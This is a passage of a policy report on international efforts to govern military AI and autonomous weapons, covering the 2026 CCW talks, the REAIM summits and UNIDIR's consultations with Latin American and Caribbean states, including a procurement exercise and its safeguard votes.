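The CCW expert group's mandate ended in September 2026. Its task, according to its chair in a United Nations (2026) transcript, was to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was progress after more than a decade of discussion, but an expert group's report does not create a legally binding definition.

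In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) is much more critical and calls the report heavily watered down. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. He gives the most detailed account of what followed at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November.

Brazil, Mexico and Panama proposed opening negotiations, along with Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold writes that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. Russia and the United States then weakened the text in stages. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the draft still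 provided for states to negotiate prohibitions and restrictions, but by 3:30 a.m. the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The conference finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes this as two years to suggest rules that could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

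The result is a setback for the 12 Latin American states that had supported the two-tier text. They can keep arguing for prohibitions within the process, but its mandate no longer mentions prohibitions, and any party can still refuse a binding result. The majority that Løvold describes would have more influence in the General Assembly or through Article 8 if its members were willing to proceed without Russia and the United States.

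### The separate UN track on military AI

General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, asked governments about the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with specific attention to areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. These include intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber defence and support for commanders' decisions. Its scope is close to REAIM's and includes most of the military uses that interested the delegations in Santiago.

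The UN Secretary-General's report, *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar y sus implicaciones* (2025), contains replies from 31 states that answered by 11 April 2025. Five are from the region: Argentina, Chile, El Salvador, Mexico and Peru. All five are on the Korean list of Santiago participants. The report has no replies from Brazil, Costa Rica or any Caribbean state, though the UN said it would publish late replies online. Governments had only two months to respond, which is difficult for a small foreign ministry.

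The report's summary includes concerns also raised in Santiago, such as the spread of AI to non-state groups, dependence on outside suppliers and technological inequality between states. It also lists border security and counter-terrorism among the possible uses. The summary usually attributes such points to "several states", so it does not show how many Latin American governments held them.

Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was fairly favourable towards military AI in its reply. It expected AI to improve strategic analysis, logistics, cyber defence, peacekeeping, humanitarian missions and the verification of arms control agreements. It wanted military AI to comply with humanitarian and human rights law, and wanted humans to control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chile also asked for safeguards to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors", provided that these did not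 undermine fair access to AI for civilian purposes. This resembles the concern raised in Santiago that controls aimed at criminals could also disadvantage poorer states.

Most of Chile's practical proposals concern national strategies, exchanges of good practice, confidence-building measures and training for developing countries. In this document, Chile supports a common understanding on autonomous weapons but does not ask for a treaty. Seven months later, it said it was ready to negotiate one in the CCW. The two positions are consistent because the resolution had asked mainly about uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

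Chile also drew attention to the Mendoza Declaration, which the defence ministers of the Americas issued after meeting in Argentina from 13 to 16 October 2024. According to Chile, the ministers recommended the ethical use of AI in defence and wanted to take account of economic and technological differences between countries. They also proposed cooperation to share knowledge, agree standards and develop the capacity to use AI in defence. The United States and Canada belong to the ministers' conference, so the declaration is not a purely Latin American and Caribbean position. The ministers wanted to adopt AI responsibly, whereas the states behind the Belén Communiqué wanted legal limits on one kind of weapon.

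The Netherlands presented a follow-up resolution to the First Committee in 2025, with 63 co-sponsors. According to the United Nations transcript, its main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch delegation said it did not presume a fixed endpoint, so governments could take part without committing to a treaty.

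## What reached the Seoul summit and what followed

UNIDIR published Afina's report on all five consultations in September 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. It remains the main public record of what the region's officials said, and nobody appears to have published a separate summary of the Santiago discussion. Afina wrote the report as UNIDIR's reflections, and the states did not agree on its text, so it does not commit any government to the views in it.

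| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Six points of convergence | The opportunities of responsible AI; compliance with international law and ethics; the human element as a basis for accountability; involvement of companies, researchers and civil society; regional dialogue; capacity-building |
| Five points of divergence | Local circumstances; regulatory approaches and legal traditions; priorities and perceptions of risk; resources; the desired outcome |
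| Five recommendations | Put training and information exchange first; turn principles into practice; make the various international processes complement each other; research neglected subjects such as data governance and computing power; think further about where the "military domain" ends |

The governments often agreed only on the broad subject. Most wanted to hear from industry, for example, but some thought only states should make norms, while others wanted companies and civil society to have a place in formal talks. The governments also did not agree on what "responsible" means.

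Most of the recommendations are practical. Afina proposes certified training and a way for policymakers to work regularly with technical specialists, as cyber diplomats already do with computer emergency response teams, which handle attacks on networks. She does not recommend a treaty or any other particular outcome.

### The Blueprint for Action and the Santiago themes

The Blueprint for Action has 20 numbered paragraphs on AI's effects on peace and security, its responsible use and its future governance. Officials in Seoul described it as more "action-oriented" than the Call to Action from The Hague, Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* (Reuters). Neither document is legally binding. The table compares the text published by REAIM (2024) with six themes from Santiago.

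| Santiago theme | Treatment in the Blueprint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law | Paragraph 7 includes it, "as applicable", in the law that AI must comply with | Present, but less prominent |
| Misuse by armed groups and criminals | Paragraph 5 covers terrorist groups and weapons of mass destruction; paragraph 6 covers "irresponsible actors" | Weakened |
| Capacity-building | Paragraphs 15 and 16 support it, especially for developing countries | Present |
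| Regional dialogue | Paragraphs 10 and 20 commit endorsers to continuing it | Present |
| Links to UN processes | Paragraph 19 lists the CCW expert group, other disarmament bodies and the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons | Present, without a call for a treaty |
| Policing, border security and organised crime | None | Missing |

The words "as applicable" do little to weaken human rights law, which applies in both peace and war. The Blueprint differs more in emphasis, since its introduction singles out humanitarian law and none of its 20 paragraphs covers the right to life or the use of lethal force outside armed conflict. Paragraph 7 does include "regional instruments", which could include the American Convention on Human Rights.

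Officials in Santiago were worried about gangs and guerrillas, but the Blueprint mentions neither. Paragraph 6 calls for controls to keep harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors, as long as they do not undermine fair access to AI in "non-military domains". That condition only partly meets poorer states' concern that such controls would hurt them too, because it could help a government that wants cheap surveillance drones for its police but not one that wants them for its army. Chile used very similar wording in its 2025 reply to the UN, so its officials evidently found the paragraph acceptable.

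The commitment to capacity-building has no budget, deadline or institution to carry it out. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argues that the Blueprint as a whole will not advance the governance of military AI unless countries commit resources. This criticism is particularly relevant to Latin America and the Caribbean, where states wanted the OAS to extend its cyber security courses to AI, an expansion that would need funding.

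Paragraph 19 refers to "relevant regional and international conferences" but does not name the one in Costa Rica that produced the Belén Communiqué. Governments that wanted a binding instrument on autonomous weapons therefore got an acknowledgement of the talks elsewhere but no support for their position.

### How much came from Santiago

*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's 2026 report on a second series of consultations, says that South Korea captured the regional perspectives of 2024 in the Blueprint. South Korea helped to fund the report, but the claim is plausible because many themes appear in both the regional perspectives and the Blueprint.

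Individual paragraphs are much harder to credit to one meeting. Capacity-building and regional dialogue had support across the regions. African states also emphasised human rights law, and armed groups came up in every consultation. Only the Santiago meeting had policing and organised crime on its agenda, so a passage on either would have been the clearest sign of its influence. No such passage appears, but that does not mean South Korea ignored the region. The summit was about the military domain, and governments had not agreed whether action against organised crime belongs in it.

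Before the summit, South Korea held online consultations on the draft. A few states later told UNIDIR that they had taken part and appreciated the consultations, while a few others said they first saw the text in Seoul. Afina does not name the states in either group.

### Who endorsed the Blueprint

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that 61 states supported the Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported in *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) that 96 countries attended. Roughly a third of those present therefore did not endorse the Blueprint, including China, India and Israel.

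Neither source lists all 61 endorsers, and it is unclear which of the 14 Santiago participants endorsed the document. The reasons for declining are better known because UNIDIR asked governments about them during the second series of consultations in 2025.

### The New York consultation

The second consultation for Latin America and the Caribbean, again the last of five consultations, took place in New York and online on 8 and 9 December 2025. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands hosted it, this time without a co-host from the region. The agenda again covered policing and organised crime as well as military uses. UNIDIR ran the meeting and followed it with a one-day round table for the region's companies, researchers and civil society.

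Afina does not list the participating countries. New York was a practical choice for small states, which have UN missions there and could take part without paying for travel. The location may also have affected the discussion, because diplomats at those missions work on UN disarmament every day and probably give it more weight than a defence ministry would.

#### Objections to the Blueprint

States from the region gave two particular reasons for not endorsing REAIM's documents, one of which was the documents' approach to risk. They wanted more emphasis on preventing and reducing the risks of military AI before harm occurs, whereas many European and North American officials were satisfied with the existing text. Many of the region's states also thought international discussions should focus mainly on risks.

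The other reason was the Blueprint's reference to nuclear weapons. Paragraph 5 calls for human control over all actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment", which is meant to prevent such decisions from being handed to a machine. But a 1967 treaty made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and many of the region's governments support the 2017 treaty banning the weapons. Some feared that the wording could legitimise nuclear weapons by treating their use as a decision a state is entitled to make.

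The drafters had partly anticipated this objection, since the same paragraph preserves "the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", but that did not satisfy these states. Not every state in the region shared the objection. Chile's 2025 reply to the UN asked for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials from some other regions considered nuclear weapons one of the easier subjects for REAIM to make progress on, for example by encouraging dialogue between rivals. A future text might satisfy both sides if it stated the case against the weapons more strongly alongside the demand for human control. Several governments asked for future REAIM documents to acknowledge these sensitivities explicitly.

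Afina reports other, administrative obstacles for the five regions together. Some governments had no national policy on military AI to judge the text against. Others needed clearance from several ministries, or had no ministry clearly in charge. The organisers sometimes invited ministries of the same government separately, which caused friction between them. Visas and the reliance on English made attendance harder. A missing endorsement is therefore weak evidence of opposition, and many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the consultations.

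#### Lethality as an "opportunity"

UNIDIR asked participants about the opportunities and risks of military AI. Several states, particularly from Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to including greater lethality among the opportunities. They argued that this contradicted the idea of responsibility and the aim of promoting peace. They generally welcomed the use of AI in logistics, recruitment, humanitarian work, the protection of civilians and peacekeeping.

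Governments at the other end of the debate considered it responsible to adopt military AI, given how war is changing, as long as its use complied with international law. The two views are partly about different things. A more accurate weapon may kill more of its intended targets and fewer bystanders, so an army could describe it as both more lethal and more humane. The objecting states could accept that description and still not want an international forum to promote such weapons.

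#### What the region's armed forces do

Much of the work of these armed forces does not involve combat. Participants mentioned building infrastructure such as airports, and Afina lists disaster relief, help in pandemics and cyber defence among the tasks that AI could support. This makes the military domain harder to define. In 2024 the problem was mainly that police do work which soldiers do elsewhere, but officials in New York also described soldiers doing jobs held by civilians in other places.

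A rule based on who uses a system could therefore cover software that an army uses to plan flood relief, while a rule based on what the system does would exclude it. Some participants in the 2025 series suggested learning from the International Criminal Court, which looks at functions rather than formal labels. Afina avoided the problem by using the widest possible definition in her report.

#### The shortage of experts

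Participants also thought the region lacked an established community of experts on military AI. Countries differ greatly in their capacity, and no region-wide network connects lawyers, engineers, officials and companies. Some governments consult mainly their defence colleges.

The shortage matters because a foreign ministry with nobody to consult will find it hard to comment on a draft declaration in the few weeks before a summit. Afina's examples of national AI strategies that governments mentioned during the 2025 series also suggest a shortage, since all eight countries are in Africa or Asia or, like Azerbaijan, on the edge of Europe. Latin American governments may still have strategies, but any they have were evidently less prominent in the discussion.

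### The procurement exercise

Each 2025 consultation included a tabletop exercise, in which participants worked through a fictional crisis. Playing officials of a state in an escalating conflict, they had two months to buy three AI systems:

- electronic warfare equipment, to disrupt an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of stealthy drones, to find and track illicit goods moved by the enemy
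- a decision-support system, to help commanders with decisions that include the use of force.

UNIDIR offered ten possible safeguards, and each participant chose three for each system. The table gives the share of votes in the Latin American and Caribbean group.

| Safeguard | Electronic warfare (%) | Drone swarm (%) | Decision support (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regular legal reviews | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.5 |
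| Regular performance reviews | 20.8 | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Independent third-party review | 8.3 | 0 | 11.1 |
| Buyer's full control of maintenance | 8.3 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Buyer's full control of decommissioning | 0 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Access to training data, test results and other information from before deployment | 0 | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| Digital forensics, to trace what went wrong | 8.3 | 8.3 | 14.8 |
| Supplier's duty to keep the system reliable | 29.2 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
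| Supplier's duty to disclose new vulnerabilities | 12.5 | 4.2 | 14.8 |
| Supplier's "backdoor" for monitoring the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group put legal reviews first for the drone swarm, at 25 per cent, compared with 6.5 to 15.6 per cent in the other regions. Legal reviews also came first for decision support, where the other regions gave them almost as many votes. For electronic warfare, the group cared most about reliability. Nobody in the group chose access to pre-deployment information, although Afina names it as one of the leading safeguards for that system across the regions.

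The percentages fit totals of 24 votes for each of the first two systems and 27 for the third, which implies only eight or nine voters. The 25 per cent for legal reviews therefore represents six people, and would have been about four points lower if one of them had chosen differently. By the same calculation, about 45 people voted on electronic warfare in Nairobi. The voters also included experts from outside government. Afina warns against treating the results as regional positions, and this warning is especially important for the smallest group.

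The discussion around the votes is more useful than the votes themselves. Across the series, many participants wanted the buyer to take over maintenance completely, but most of them acknowledged that their countries lacked the staff to do it. Independent reviewers could supply the missing expertise, but this would put military secrets at some risk. Participants suggested vetting the reviewers thoroughly or giving the job to a parliamentary body.

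In the second half of the exercise, participants reviewed a system that had worked as intended but still caused unintended harm, then one that had malfunctioned. They pointed out that buyers in developing countries could have no legal remedy against a foreign supplier unless the contract specified who was liable after the sale. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean could act on this without waiting for an international agreement.

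### What states wanted from REAIM

Governments valued REAIM mainly as an informal place to learn about the technology and meet the companies that make it. Some said its documents had helped them write national policies. The clearest examples came from African states, where several strategies appeared in 2024 and 2025. Afina reports no comparable effect in Latin America and the Caribbean.

The main doubt was about REAIM's position outside the UN. Many states in several regions preferred to keep formal talks between governments within the UN, where the rules of procedure are clear and every member can take part. States with few diplomats and little money said they would prioritize the First Committee. Some participants saw REAIM as led by the West, and a few asked how the hosts decided whom to invite. The incomplete attendance in Santiago raises the same question.

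Their proposals included a written strategy for REAIM, a single contact point, and invitations to regional organisations. They also suggested that a UN body coordinate regional training. These changes would make REAIM a place for practical work and leave negotiations to the UN. This would suit the region's many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, as long as governments did not use REAIM's voluntary documents as an excuse to avoid binding rules.

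### The A Coruña summit

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the New York consultation. That left little time for the region's views to influence the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*.

*A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers of the document as of July 2026, compared with 61 for the Blueprint. Neither the United States nor China was on the list. The only endorsers from Latin America and the Caribbean were Chile, Ecuador and Panama. Chile and Ecuador had attended the Santiago consultation, but Panama had not. Costa Rica, which had co-hosted that meeting, was not on the list, nor were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. No Caribbean island state endorsed the document.

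Eight of the Santiago participants missing from the list, including Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico, signed a paper in November 2025 saying they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in the CCW, so the low number does not mean that the region's governments were indifferent to rules on military AI. The eight countries' absence is consistent with the preference for UN talks and the objections to the Blueprint that officials described in New York, although slow domestic approval could also explain some cases. Chile, Ecuador and Panama endorsed the Blueprint and signed the CCW paper, so they evidently saw no conflict between endorsing a voluntary document and seeking a binding one.
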